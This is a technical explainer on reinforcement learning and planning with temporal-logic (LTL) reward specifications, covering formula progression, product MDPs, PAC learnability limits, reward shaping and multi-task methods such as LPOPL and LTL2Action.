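Q = (¬r ∧ ¬b) W ((r ∧ R) ∨ (b ∧ ¬r))

Nothing happens while the robot stays off red and blue. If it reaches red first, or red and blue together, R takes over. If it reaches blue first, the formula is satisfied without any payment. On the trace from the first section, progression gives:

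| Step | Label | Formula before | Result if nothing is paid | Reward | Formula kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | Q | Q | none | Q |
| 1 | {r} | Q | R | none | R |
| 2 | {b} | R | R | none | R |
| 3 | {g} | R | false | paid | true |
| 4 | ∅ | true | true | none | true |

At step 3, the program first progresses R without a reward and gets (true ∧ false) ∨ (false ∧ R), which is false. It therefore gives the reward and progresses R again with $ true, which results in true.

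If the robot steps on blue first, Q also progresses to true, but without a reward. In $FLTL, true means that the formula will give no further rewards, so success and failure lead to the same residual formula. A penalty for failure requires a second formula with a negative reward, such as (¬r ∧ ¬b) W (r ∨ (b ∧ $)) with a reward of −1. In general, a reward function is a list of formulas, each with its own reward value. The program progresses all of them and adds up the rewards they give at each step.

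Some formulas don't describe sensible rewards. For example, X p → $ requires a reward now if p will be true at the next step. That isn't known yet, so the program gives no reward and keeps ¬p as the residual formula. If p is then true, the formula becomes false, and it is too late to give the reward. Another such formula, G(p → $) ∨ G(¬p → $), doesn't determine whether to reward p or its absence. Thiébaux and colleagues proved that progression gives the correct rewards for formulas without such defects, provided that no residual formula is false. If one becomes false, their program reports an error and shows the sequence that caused it, and the user has to correct the formula. The past logic avoids this problem because its formulas can't refer to the future.

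### How small can the resulting MDP be?

Pairing each environment state with its residual formulas makes the reward Markovian again. Two pairs count as the same state if they have the same environment state, the same current reward and equivalent residual formulas. Thiébaux and colleagues showed that the resulting MDP is "blind minimal", meaning as small as possible for a method that doesn't look ahead beyond the states the solver has reached. It may still contain distinctions that turn out not to matter.

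One of their examples shows the difference. Both p and q start out false, and the agent earns a reward whenever q is true and p was true two steps ago. One action can make p, q or both true as long as p is false. The other can make only q true, and only while both are false. If p becomes true without q, neither action can change anything, so the agent can never earn a reward. The different translations produce MDPs of different sizes:

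| Method | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Original problem, without memory | 4 |
| Past logic, tracking every part of the formula | 8 |
| Past logic, after preprocessing all states | 6 |
| $FLTL with progression | 7 |

Progression creates one more state than the preprocessing method because it keeps track of how long p has been true even after q has become impossible, and detecting that this is pointless requires looking ahead. But a solver that never explores this dead end doesn't create the extra state, whereas the preprocessing method has to examine every state first. When rewards depend on a long history, even the minimal MDP can be exponentially larger than the original problem, so building only part of it is more useful.

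Thiébaux and colleagues implemented the translations in one program, NMRDPP, and compared them. The best choice depended on factors such as how uncertain the actions were, which kinds of history earned rewards, how the user wrote the formulas and whether the rewards affected the best policy. They ruled out one method because it consistently performed worse than the others. They also found problems with the claim that the preprocessing method always produces a minimal MDP.

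NMRDPP accepts TLPlan-style control rules alongside reward formulas and progresses both as it explores. At the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, it came second in the track that allowed handwritten advice. It also came second among planners without such advice on problems outside the blocks and logistics domains. Like the earlier methods for history-dependent rewards, it plans with user-supplied transition probabilities, although progression itself doesn't need them.

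## How does the remaining formula serve as a learning agent's memory?

A reinforcement-learning agent lacks the transition probabilities that NMRDPP required, but it can pair each environment state with a residual formula, as NMRDPP did. These pairs are the states of an ordinary MDP, called the product MDP, and the agent chooses each action based only on the current pair.

### Building the product

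Vaezipoor and colleagues start from an environment without rewards, a labelling function L(s, a) and a set of tasks. The product MDP then has these parts:

- States: all pairs ⟨s, φ⟩ of an environment state s and a formula φ from the progression closure, which contains every formula that progression can reach from the tasks.
- Start: the environment draws its first state as usual, and a separate random draw picks the episode's task.
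- Transitions: action a leads from ⟨s, φ⟩ to ⟨s′, φ′⟩ with probability p(s′ | s, a) if φ′ = prog(L(s, a), φ), and with probability 0 otherwise.
- Terminal states: all pairs in which s is terminal in the environment or φ is true or false.
- Reward: 1 if prog(L(s, a), φ) is true, −1 if it is false, and 0 otherwise.

All the randomness comes from the environment, since the state, the action and the old formula determine the new formula. For the robot's task T, which is ¬b U (r ∧ F g), some transitions are:

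| Current pair | Action | Next pair | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨white, T⟩ | move to red | ⟨red, T⟩ | 0 |
| ⟨red, T⟩ | move to white | ⟨white, F g⟩ | 0 |
| ⟨green, T⟩ | move to white | ⟨white, T⟩ | 0 |
| ⟨green, F g⟩ | move to white | ⟨white, true⟩ | 1 |
| ⟨blue, T⟩ | move to white | ⟨white, false⟩ | −1 |

In the third and fourth rows, the robot makes the same move from the same green square but earns different rewards. This made the reward non-Markovian in the original environment, but the two rows start from different states in the product. On a grid of 49 squares, T needs only 49 × 4 = 196 pairs if the program merges equivalent formulas.

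A learning agent never has to write out the product. After each action, the environment supplies s′ and the program computes φ′, which together give a sampled transition. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of construction a sampling-based reduction because it uses the original environment as a black box.

Planners need an explicit model instead. In *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (2018), Camacho, Chen and colleagues built one for existing planning programs, using automaton states in place of residual formulas. They split every step into three: acting, updating the automaton and giving the reward. This triples the number of steps, so they replaced the discount factor γ with its cube root to keep the returns comparable.

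The penalty for violating the formula is optional. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a reward of 1 when the formula is first satisfied and 0 otherwise. Adding a penalty can change which policy is best. Suppose a risky route satisfies the formula with probability 0.6 and violates it with probability 0.4, while a safe route satisfies it with probability 0.3 and otherwise never finishes the task. Ignoring discounting, the risky route has an expected reward of 0.6 without a penalty and 0.2 with a penalty of 1. The safe route has an expected reward of 0.3 in both cases, so the penalty makes it the better choice.

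### Why the present pair is enough

Vaezipoor and colleagues proved that, for every starting state and task, an optimal policy based only on the current state s and the remaining formula φ has the same expected discounted return as an optimal policy based on the full history of states and actions.

If formulas are simplified completely, progressing the task through the labels of any history gives true exactly when the history is a good prefix and false exactly when it is a bad one. The product therefore gives rewards of 1 and −1 at the same moments as the reward function defined on histories.

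An agent can follow any policy for the product in the original environment by computing the residual formula from the labels and using the policy for the current pair of state and residual formula. Every sequence of states and actions has the same probability in both problems, so the expected return is the same. The best policy based on the whole history therefore does at least as well as the best policy based on the pair.

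Conversely, an agent can follow the best history-based policy inside the product and earn the same return there. Because the product is an MDP, the probabilities of future pairs and rewards depend only on the current pair and the agent's later actions. If two histories lead to the same pair, the best way to continue after one is therefore also best after the other. So some policy based on the pair alone does at least as well as the history-based one, and the two optimal returns are equal.

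The first step relies on complete simplification. For example, a program that only removes constants gives the reward for (X a) ∨ (X ¬a) one step late and can miss the penalty for a contradictory task entirely, which changes the discounted returns.

The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state of the environment. The residual formula F g records that the robot still has to reach green, but not where it last saw a green square or which doors have locked behind it. If the robot can't observe these things, it needs another memory for them. The labels must be correct too, since a detector that misses a red square leaves the robot with T instead of F g.

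Time limits complicate this further, because the best action can depend on how many steps remain, which the pair doesn't include. On their grid of letters, Vaezipoor and colleagues stop episodes after 75 steps and use a discount factor of 0.94. A reward that arrives at the limit is worth less than 1% of its original value, so the omission hardly matters. In their continuous environment, the limit is 1,000 steps and the discount factor is 0.998, so such a reward keeps about 14% of its value.

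### Exact memory and learned memory

The usual alternative is a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and updates it after each observation. Training determines what the numbers record. Kuo, Katz and Barbu used such a network for LTL tasks in 2020. It received the original formula and had to keep track of progress itself. For the robot's task, the network would have to learn from rewards alone that crossing red matters and crossing white does not. Progression gets this information from the formula before training begins.

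Vaezipoor and colleagues cite complexity theory to support their choice: algorithms can solve MDPs in polynomial time, while no algorithm can solve every partially observable MDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the second result covers all partially observable problems, whereas here the only hidden part is the task's progress, which a program can compute.

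A more persuasive argument for progression is that recurrent networks are difficult to train in practice. A recurrent network learns what to remember by tracing errors back through earlier steps, which takes a lot of computation. Vaezipoor and colleagues traced errors back only four steps when training their recurrent agents, and going further did not improve the results. In their experiments, the agents with progression did better. Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) also point out in *Live LTL Progress Tracking* that recurrent networks struggle to identify which past events matter as their memory grows.

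A recurrent network can still store information about the environment that does not appear in any formula, such as the location of a green square that is now out of sight. An agent with a limited view could use both the remaining formula and a recurrent network as memory.

### Fast or reliable?

An optimal policy for the product maximises discounted return, which isn't the same as the probability of completing the task. Suppose the robot can take a reliable route that succeeds with probability 0.9 after 20 steps, or a quick one that succeeds with probability 0.8 after 5 steps. If failure earns nothing, the expected returns are 0.9 × γ²⁰ and 0.8 × γ⁵:

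| Discount factor γ | Reliable route | Quick route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 0.998 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.90 | 0.80 |

With a discount factor of 0.94, the quick route is worth more than twice as much as the slower one, although it fails twice as often. The agent would accept a drop in the probability of success from 0.9 to 0.8 to save just two steps. With a discount factor of 0.998, it would do so only to save 59 steps or more.

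*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) interprets discounting as a chance that the episode ends at each step. A discount factor of 0.94 is equivalent to a 6% chance at every step that the episode ends without further reward, and the agent maximises its probability of finishing the task before this happens. The episode has a 73% chance of lasting 5 steps and a 29% chance of lasting 20. This objective is sensible if the robot's battery could fail at any moment or if delay matters, but it is wrong if the user only cares whether the robot completes the task.

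Raising the discount factor reduces the problem. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves, for a related way of assigning rewards, that the expected return approaches the probability of satisfying the formula as the discount factor approaches 1. For a fixed finite environment, some value below 1 is high enough to make the most reliable policy optimal. In the example, any value above about 0.992 works. But calculating that threshold requires the success probabilities and route lengths, which the agent doesn't know in advance.

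*DeepLTL* (2024) describes another remedy, eventual discounting, which applies the discount only when the task's automaton visits an accepting state. If a task can be finished and the agent is treated as staying in the state true forever afterward, it collects γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which adds up to γ/(1 − γ) no matter when it arrived. The expected return is then proportional to the probability of success. But the agent has no reason to hurry, since finishing after 1,000 steps earns as much as finishing after ten.

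### What can finite data guarantee?

If the aim is to maximise the probability of success, we would like a guarantee that the agent has learned a good policy after a certain number of steps. The standard guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must find a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

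Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that such a guarantee is possible for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed number H, the first H labels always settle whether the trace satisfies it. X r is finitary, with H = 2, but F g isn't, because the robot may reach green after any number of steps, and neither is the robot's task T. So being co-safe isn't enough for a PAC guarantee.

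The proof for a goal such as F g uses a very small environment in which a robot faces two doors. One leads to a green square and the other to a pit the robot can't leave. Each push on a door opens it with probability c and otherwise changes nothing. The best policy is to keep pushing the door to the green square, which succeeds with probability 1, but the robot doesn't know which door that is.

Until a door opens, the robot has no evidence about which is which. After N pushes, the probability that neither has opened is (1 − c)^N. Whatever policy the algorithm then picks, its success probabilities in the two possible arrangements add up to 1, so it can't be nearly optimal in both. In at least one arrangement, the algorithm therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − c)^N. Keeping this below δ requires

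N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − c)

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the minimum number of pushes is:

| Chance c that a push opens the door | Pushes needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 |
| 0.000001 | about 2.3 million |

Since c can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of pushes is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues extended the argument to every formula that isn't finitary, including safety formulas such as G ¬b. They also ran existing learning algorithms on a version of the two-door environment, and the number of samples needed rose steeply as c fell. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for reaching a target or for staying safe.

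The theorem means that someone who knows nothing about the transition probabilities can't tell in advance how much training will be enough to learn F g. Better memory doesn't help, since F g stays the same until the robot succeeds. Agents can still learn F g easily in most environments.

Discounting changes the goal, which makes a learning guarantee possible. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that discounted rewards from a reward machine are PAC-learnable. They are learnable because distant rewards add little to the total. With a discount factor of 0.94, a reward of 1 that arrives after 75 or more steps is worth less than 0.01, so an algorithm can ignore everything beyond that point and still be accurate to within 0.01.

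The right door always leads to green eventually, but if c = 0.001, it takes 1,000 pushes on average, so its expected discounted return is only about 0.015. The wrong door never leads to green and earns 0. An algorithm with a permitted error of 0.05 may therefore choose either door and still meet its guarantee. Alur and colleagues proved more generally that no sampling-based reduction from reaching a target to discounted reward can ensure that nearly optimal policies for the reward are also nearly optimal for the original goal.

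A guarantee is also possible if the task has a deadline, such as reaching green within 100 steps, because the deadline makes the task finitary. Knowing a lower limit on the transition probabilities also works, because it rules out arbitrarily small values of c.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) guess this limit when it is unknown. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ. It collects enough data to find a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. The guess is eventually low enough, and the failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The permitted error also eventually drops below the gap between the best policies and the next best, so from some stage on the algorithm produces only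 optimal policies.

This result applies to co-safe tasks through the product MDP, where completing the task means reaching a pair whose formula is true. The algorithm optimises the probability of success without discounting. But the user can't tell when it has reached the decisive stage, because that depends on the unknown probabilities.

### Rewards before the end

Even in an environment with no rare transitions, an agent may take a long time to find its first reward, because the product gives none until the formula becomes true or false. If only one sequence of ten moves completes the task and the agent chooses among four moves at random, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Vaezipoor and colleagues limited tasks in their continuous environment to sequences of one or two goals because longer ones had this problem.

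The obvious solution is to reward progress, for example by giving the robot a bonus for reaching red, but poorly chosen bonuses can change which policy is best. If the robot received a bonus for every visit to red, it might keep returning there and never go to green.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. It assigns each residual formula φ a number, its potential, written here as pot(φ). When the formula changes from φ to φ′, the agent receives the extra reward

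γ · pot(φ′) − pot(φ)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that bonuses of this form leave the optimal policies unchanged. Over an episode that starts with φ₀ and ends with φₙ, the discounted bonuses add up to γⁿ · pot(φₙ) − pot(φ₀), because the potentials in between cancel. If the final potential counts as 0, the total is −pot(φ₀), which is the same for every policy, so the bonuses can't make one policy better than another.

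For the robot's task, let pot(T) = 0 and pot(F g) = 0.5. With γ = 0.94, the trace from the first section gives:

| Step | Label | Formula change | Bonus | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | T to T | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | {r} | T to F g | 0.47 | 0 |
| 2 | {b} | F g to F g | −0.03 | 0 |
| 3 | {g} | F g to true | −0.50 | 1 |

The robot gets a reward of 0.47 for reaching red, but later deductions cancel it, so the discounted bonuses add up to exactly 0 by the end. While the robot is learning, however, the reward gives it a reason to return to red before it has ever completed the task.

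Resetting the potential to 0 when an episode ends is essential, even if it ends because time has run out. Otherwise, a robot that reached red but not green would keep a bonus of 0.94¹⁰ × 0.5, or about 0.27, if the episode ended after ten steps. Camacho and colleagues therefore subtract the remaining potential in a special final action.

The reward-shaping method assigns potentials to automaton states, for example by giving higher values to states closer to acceptance and 0 to states from which success is impossible. It was tested with planners that look only a few steps ahead. In one domain, a student had to pass every course in an order that respected the prerequisites, and the only reward came at the end. On the largest problem, with four years of four courses each, none of the five planner configurations earned the reward in 30 attempts without shaping, but all five earned it every time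 with shaping.

In another test, planners fought fires on a 3 × 3 grid, with a reward of 100 for each cell that never burned for more than two turns in a row. Four of the five configurations ran out of memory without shaping, but with it they earned between 617 and 637 on average, compared with 263 for doing nothing.

The planners in these experiments knew the transition probabilities. Results for learning agents are less encouraging. *PlatoLTL* (2026) points out that the potential stays the same for as long as the formula does. In the example, the robot receives −0.03 at every step between red and green, whether it moves towards green or away from it. The bonuses therefore reward the robot for reaching red but don't guide it from there to green.

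In *PlatoLTL*'s drone experiments, agents with this kind of shaping did much worse early in training than agents without it. The shaped agents learned to crash the drones into the edge of the world, which ended the episode early. Later in training, shaping helped slightly. In a robot-arm environment, neither group made progress.

*RECREG* (2026), which studies learning under safety rules, also reports problems with potentials based on distances in an automaton. With these potentials, one learning algorithm became slightly unstable and settled on a worse policy, and another collapsed to a policy that was as safe as possible but earned no reward. A different scheme, cycle-based shaping, improved both algorithms.

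The theorem concerns only which policies are optimal, so these failures don't contradict it. Shaping can still change what an agent learns during training and where that training stops. It seems most useful when the next subgoal is close enough for the agent to find by itself.

### Tracking how the agent completed a task

By design, the remaining formula does not record how the agent made its progress. If the task is F r ∧ F g, a robot ends with the formula true whether it visits red or green first. Brindise and colleagues avoided progression because they wanted to preserve such differences. They argue that a single list of remaining requirements hides much of how an agent meets a specification.

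Their method, live LTL progress tracking, breaks the formula into its parts. For every part and every time step so far, it records whether the part is true, false or still open. Later labels can settle earlier entries. For a robot that reaches red at step 1 and green at step 3, the record is:

| Part | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | false | true | false | false |
| g | false | false | false | true |
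| F r | true | true | open | open |
| F g | true | true | true | true |
| F r ∧ F g | true | true | open | open |

The entry for the whole formula at step 0 shows that the robot has completed the task. F r is open at steps 2 and 3 because the robot may or may not visit red again. Merging repeated values in each row gives a sequence called a signature, such as "true, open" for F r. If the robot had visited green first, F g would have that signature instead. Signatures therefore distinguish the two orders but don't record exactly how long each part took.

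Brindise and colleagues proved that every "true" or "false" in the record is correct however the trace continues. An "open" entry, however, can also mean that the algorithm missed a contradiction. For example, p ∧ ¬p stays open for as long as p does. The total work grows with the square of the trace's length, because the algorithm revisits all earlier steps after each new label.

The record's extra detail makes it a poor replacement for the residual formula as memory. For the rule G(p → X q), an automaton needs four states, while the record allows up to 3⁵ = 243 combinations of values for each time step. An agent that acted on the full record would have to learn separately about many situations that require the same behaviour.

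The record is more promising for encouraging variety. Brindise and colleagues sketch a reward machine that rewards the agent only when its record differs from its earlier ones, to encourage new ways of doing the task. Unlike potential-based shaping, this changes which policies are optimal. They provide a prototype program and small worked examples but no reinforcement-learning experiments, so it is unknown whether the method helps agents explore or the records stay manageable on long tasks.

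## How can an agent learn many tasks at once from shared remaining formulas?

Tasks that begin differently can end the same way. If one task is to fetch a cup and take it to the sink, and another is to fetch a plate and take it to the sink, both have the same remaining formula once the robot has fetched the item. LTL Progression for Off-Policy Learning (LPOPL), by Toro Icarte and colleagues, was the first reinforcement-learning method to use progression to find such shared parts.

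LPOPL builds on Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards. For each state s and action a, Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted return the agent will receive if it takes a in s and acts optimally afterwards. When the action leads to state s′ and reward r, the agent corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves. Because the rule uses the best next action rather than the one the agent takes, the agent can learn the best policy while following another, which is called off-policy learning. While learning, the agent typically takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

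### The algorithm

LPOPL first computes the progression closure of all the tasks using the same exhaustive search that turns residual formulas into an automaton. It then creates a separate value function, Q(ψ, s, a), for every formula ψ in the closure except true and false.

In each episode, the agent works on one task. It progresses the task as it goes and chooses actions using the value function for the current residual formula. After every move from s to s′, however, it updates all the value functions. For each ψ, it computes ψ′ = prog(L(s′), ψ) and applies

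Q(ψ, s, a) ← Q(ψ, s, a) + α [r + γ · max Q(ψ′, s′, a′) − Q(ψ, s, a)]

where r is 1 if ψ′ is true and 0 otherwise. If ψ′ is true or false, or if s′ is a dead end, nothing more can be earned and the term with γ drops out.

These updates are valid because the environment responds to a move in the same way whichever task the robot is pursuing. Only the reward and the next formula depend on the task, and the agent can compute both from the label. An ordinary learning agent could not do this, since it sees only the reward for its current task. LPOPL needs the formulas and the labelling function to make these updates.

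### One step, three updates

Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate the method with two tasks, F(b ∧ F c) and F(d ∧ F c). Both progress to F c, so LPOPL learns three value functions instead of four.

Suppose all estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The robot's current task is F(d ∧ F c), but it wanders from a white square onto b and from there onto c. It later takes the same walk again. Two of these four moves change the estimates for the first time:

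| Value function for | First walk, move from b onto c | Second walk, move from white onto b |
|---|---|---|
| F c | becomes true, reward 1: estimate rises to 0.5 | stays F c, which is worth 0.5 on b: estimate rises to 0.225 |
| F(b ∧ F c) | stays the same: estimate remains 0 | becomes F c, which is worth 0.5 on b: estimate rises to 0.225 |
| F(d ∧ F c) | stays the same: estimate remains 0 | stays the same: estimate remains 0 |

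The figure 0.225 is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5. The robot hasn't come near d and has earned nothing for its assigned task, but it has started to learn the other task. Once it finds d, it can also use what it has learned about getting from there to c, which its assigned task requires.

After b, the progression rules give F c ∨ F(b ∧ F c). The tasks share F c only if the program simplifies this formula to F c. If it merged only formulas that are equivalent in propositional logic, it would learn four value functions, and the tasks would share none of them.

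### Why splitting the task does no harm

Other methods also split tasks into parts, but many of them miss the best solution as a result. For example, suppose a robot has the task F(b ∧ F c) and two b-squares to choose from. One is 3 moves away but 10 moves from c, and the other is 5 moves away and 2 moves from c. A robot that learns "go to b" and "go to c" as separate skills heads for the nearer b and takes 13 moves in total, while going through the farther b would take 7. With γ = 0.9, it earns a discounted reward of 0.28 instead of 0.53. Such a policy is called myopic because it optimizes only for the next subgoal.

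LPOPL avoids this through the term max Q(ψ′, s′, a′) in its update. When the agent reaches b, this term is the value of F c at that square, which is 0.39 at the nearer b and 0.90 at the farther one. The agent therefore learns to go to the farther b when its task is F(b ∧ F c).

Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that LPOPL converges to an optimal policy for every task if the estimates are stored in tables. Their proof relies on the fact that the updates are ordinary Q-learning in the product MDP, whose optimal policies are also optimal for the original history-dependent rewards. Q-learning converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. LPOPL makes this condition easier to meet because one move from a square updates the estimates for that square under every formula.

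### The Minecraft experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues ran their experiments in a Minecraft-inspired grid world that Andreas, Klein and Levine had introduced in 2017. The agent collects wood, iron and grass and makes things at places such as a factory or a toolshed. The ten tasks ranged from making a plank to obtaining a gem.

The experiments used five random maps and five "adversarial" ones. The adversarial maps were the five, out of 1,000 generated, on which a policy that optimises each subtask separately falls furthest behind the best possible policy. All the methods used small neural networks instead of tables, and each ran three times per map for 100,000 training steps. An agent moved on to the next task once it had solved the current one within 100 steps in at least 90% of its episodes.

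LPOPL had three rivals:

- DQN-L gives a neural network the state and the progressed formula and trains it in the product MDP. It has one network per task.
- HRL-E learns one skill per proposition, such as "get wood", and a controller that decides which skill to use next. The controller also sees the progressed formula.
- HRL-L is the same, except that it only considers skills that would advance the formula. If F a ∧ F b remains, it offers the controller just the skills for a and b.

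In the first experiment, every task was a fixed sequence. To make a bed, for example, the agent had to get wood, use the toolshed, get grass and use a workbench, in that order. LPOPL learned 27 value functions and reached the optimal solution on all ten tasks. HRL-E and HRL-L both learned worse policies because their skills are myopic, and the gap between HRL-L and LPOPL was especially clear on the adversarial maps. DQN-L avoids this problem by treating the task as a whole, but it still did worse than LPOPL. Toro Icarte and colleagues say this is mainly because DQN-L does not use the structure of the formula to break up the problem.

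LPOPL and HRL-L improved at a similar rate at first, even though LPOPL learns 27 value functions and HRL-L learns only eight skills. This comparison counts steps taken in the environment and leaves out computation, and LPOPL has to train 27 networks at every step.

The tasks shared few residual formulas. *Reward Machines* (2020), a later paper on the same domain, lists the ten sequences, which have 32 steps in total. Without sharing, there would be 32 residual formulas, each with its own value function. Sharing saves only five value functions, all for final steps such as "use the toolshed". Most of LPOPL's advantage in this experiment therefore probably came from updating every value function after every move, rather than from having fewer to learn.

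The second experiment removed unnecessary ordering. The bed needs both grass and a plank, but the agent can get them in either order:

F(wood ∧ F(toolshed ∧ F workbench)) ∧ F(grass ∧ F workbench)

This raises the number of residual formulas for the bed from four to six, and the number of value functions for all ten tasks to 34. HRL-L now also needed ten controllers, which it had not needed when only one skill could advance the formula. LPOPL again reached the optimum, which was 8% higher than for the fixed sequences. So part of the gain came from writing the tasks better, and any method that can handle free ordering could benefit.

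In the third experiment, the agent also had to be in a shelter at night, to avoid zombies. Each step took an hour, episodes began at noon, and night lasted from 9 pm to 5 am. The agent therefore had nine steps before it had to be indoors. With n for "it is night" and h for "the agent is at the shelter", each subformula F φ became

(n → h) U (φ ∧ (n → h))

The rule applies only until the task is complete, which keeps the formula co-safe. These tasks were considerably harder, and the agents moved on from a task once they solved it in 50% of their episodes instead of 90%. LPOPL still did better than the other three methods.

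The experiments support the claim that myopic skills reduce reward, but half of the maps were chosen to make that reduction large. Toro Icarte and colleagues left open whether LPOPL would outperform hierarchical methods in more complex environments.

Some evidence on this comes from a related method, QRM, which applies the same updates to the states of reward machines (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018, *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*). QRM also clearly outperformed hierarchical methods in a continuous world where the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a given order.

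*Reward Machines* illustrates myopia with a simulated robot that runs back and forth between two points. With a successor of QRM, the robot learned to brake before each point so that it could turn quickly, and it completed about nine laps per episode. With a hierarchical method, it ran at full speed until it reached the point, overshot, and completed about six laps.

### Too many value functions

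LPOPL needs a value function for every residual formula. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the worst-case number of these formulas as exponential in the length of the original formula, though for LTL in general it is doubly exponential. Even a simple task like visiting ten places in any order requires 1,023 value functions, and the agent has to update all of them after every move.

They saw no such growth in their own tasks, and suggested running the updates in parallel or updating only a sample of the value functions at each step. Sampling reduces the work per step, but the agent still has to store every value function.

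CRM, the successor of QRM, has a single value function that also takes the machine's state as input. After each move, it generates one imagined experience for every machine state and learns from all of them. With tables, this is exactly the same as QRM. With neural networks, one network replaces many, but it has to be larger. In the world of coloured balls, CRM needed layers of 1,024 units to match QRM, which used several networks with layers of 64 units. CRM also still goes through every machine state at every step, so it doesn't reduce the number of updates.

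### New tasks

LPOPL can perform a new task without further training only if the task is already in its closure. To measure how restrictive this is, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *LTL-Transfer*, trained LPOPL on 50 formulas and tested it on new ones in a Minecraft-like grid. It did worse than an agent that acted at random for 500 steps, because it doesn't attempt a formula for which it has no value function.

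The closure is also limited because progression removes the requirements that the agent has met and leaves the later ones. A robot that has learned to fetch coffee and take it to the office has a value function for "go to the office" but none for "fetch coffee". It can therefore reuse "go to the office" when the new task is to fetch mail and take it there, but it has nothing to reuse when the new task is to fetch coffee and take it to the kitchen.

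*Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by adding an operator, "then". A task written as "φ then ψ" can be split at that point, so the agent also learns φ as a separate task. When new tasks arrive, the method adds the missing formulas and uses old value functions as starting estimates for the new ones. For "φ and ψ", averaging the two old functions worked best. For "φ or ψ", it was best to use the function with the higher value in the current state, and for "φ then ψ", the function for φ.

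Agents received a series of tasks, two at a time. From the second pair onwards, agents that started from a combination of the old functions learned faster than agents using QRM from scratch, even when the functions were combined in the least suitable way. The combined estimates may be myopic, but further learning can correct them.

*Exploiting Contextual Structure to Generate Useful Auxiliary Tasks* (2023) presents a method that prepares an agent for new tasks. While the agent works on a given task, the method generates related ones and uses LPOPL's updates to learn them from the same experience.

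LTL-Transfer, a method by Liu and colleagues, aims to handle new formulas without further training. It splits the policies that LPOPL has learned into skills. Each skill maintains one condition until it brings about another, as in "avoid wood until you have an axe". Trial runs are used to estimate how likely each skill is to succeed from each square. For a new formula, the program builds a reward machine, deletes the transitions that no skill can safely make, and looks for a path to success through the rest.

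The conditions matter because an agent following a policy for F axe may walk through wood on the way. That would violate F wood ∧ (¬wood U axe), which forbids touching wood before getting the axe. After training on 50 formulas, LTL-Transfer completed over 90% of 500 new ones and never irreversibly violated a task. When it found no safe path, it stopped. A four-legged robot trained in simulation on two delivery tasks then performed eight new ones, and did not attempt two that its skills didn't cover.

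LTL-Transfer gives up optimality because it picks the skill most likely to achieve the next transition, without considering where that leaves the robot afterwards. LPOPL was designed to avoid this myopia. Liu and colleagues name optimal solutions as a goal for future work.

### Guarantees only for tables

The convergence theorem doesn't apply to the Minecraft experiments, because a neural network changes its estimates for many states at once and Q-learning may then fail to find the best policy. LPOPL still reached the optimum there, but it isn't guaranteed to do so elsewhere. The later work extended the method to continuous states and actions without adding such a guarantee. The convergence proofs for QRM and CRM also cover only the tabular case.

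LPOPL's main ideas have outlasted the algorithm. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) still describes methods based on progression as particularly effective for learning many tasks, and names LPOPL as one of them. But *Jaxolotl* (2026), a benchmark suite that implements six state-of-the-art methods for this setting, does not include LPOPL. The oldest of the six, by Vaezipoor and colleagues, replaces LPOPL's collection of value functions with a single policy that takes the remaining formula as part of its input.

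## How can a neural network follow formulas it has never seen?

LTL2Action, the method that Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a single policy for all formulas. If the policy learns what the symbols in a formula mean, it can follow formulas that never appeared in training.

### One policy, two inputs

At every step, the agent receives the observation and the simplified residual formula. One neural network condenses the observation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network does the same for the formula. A third network chooses an action from the two embeddings.

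Vaezipoor and colleagues trained the networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes many small changes to a policy to raise its expected return. They used the rewards of the product MDP.

Simplification also makes learning easier. Suppose a robot has the task T = ¬b U (r ∧ F g) and reaches red. Without simplification, its remaining task would be F g ∨ T, and it would have to learn from experience that this requires the same behaviour as F g.

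### Reading the syntax tree

The simplest way to feed a formula to a network is as a sequence of symbols. With each operator placed before its operands, T becomes

U ¬ b ∧ r F g

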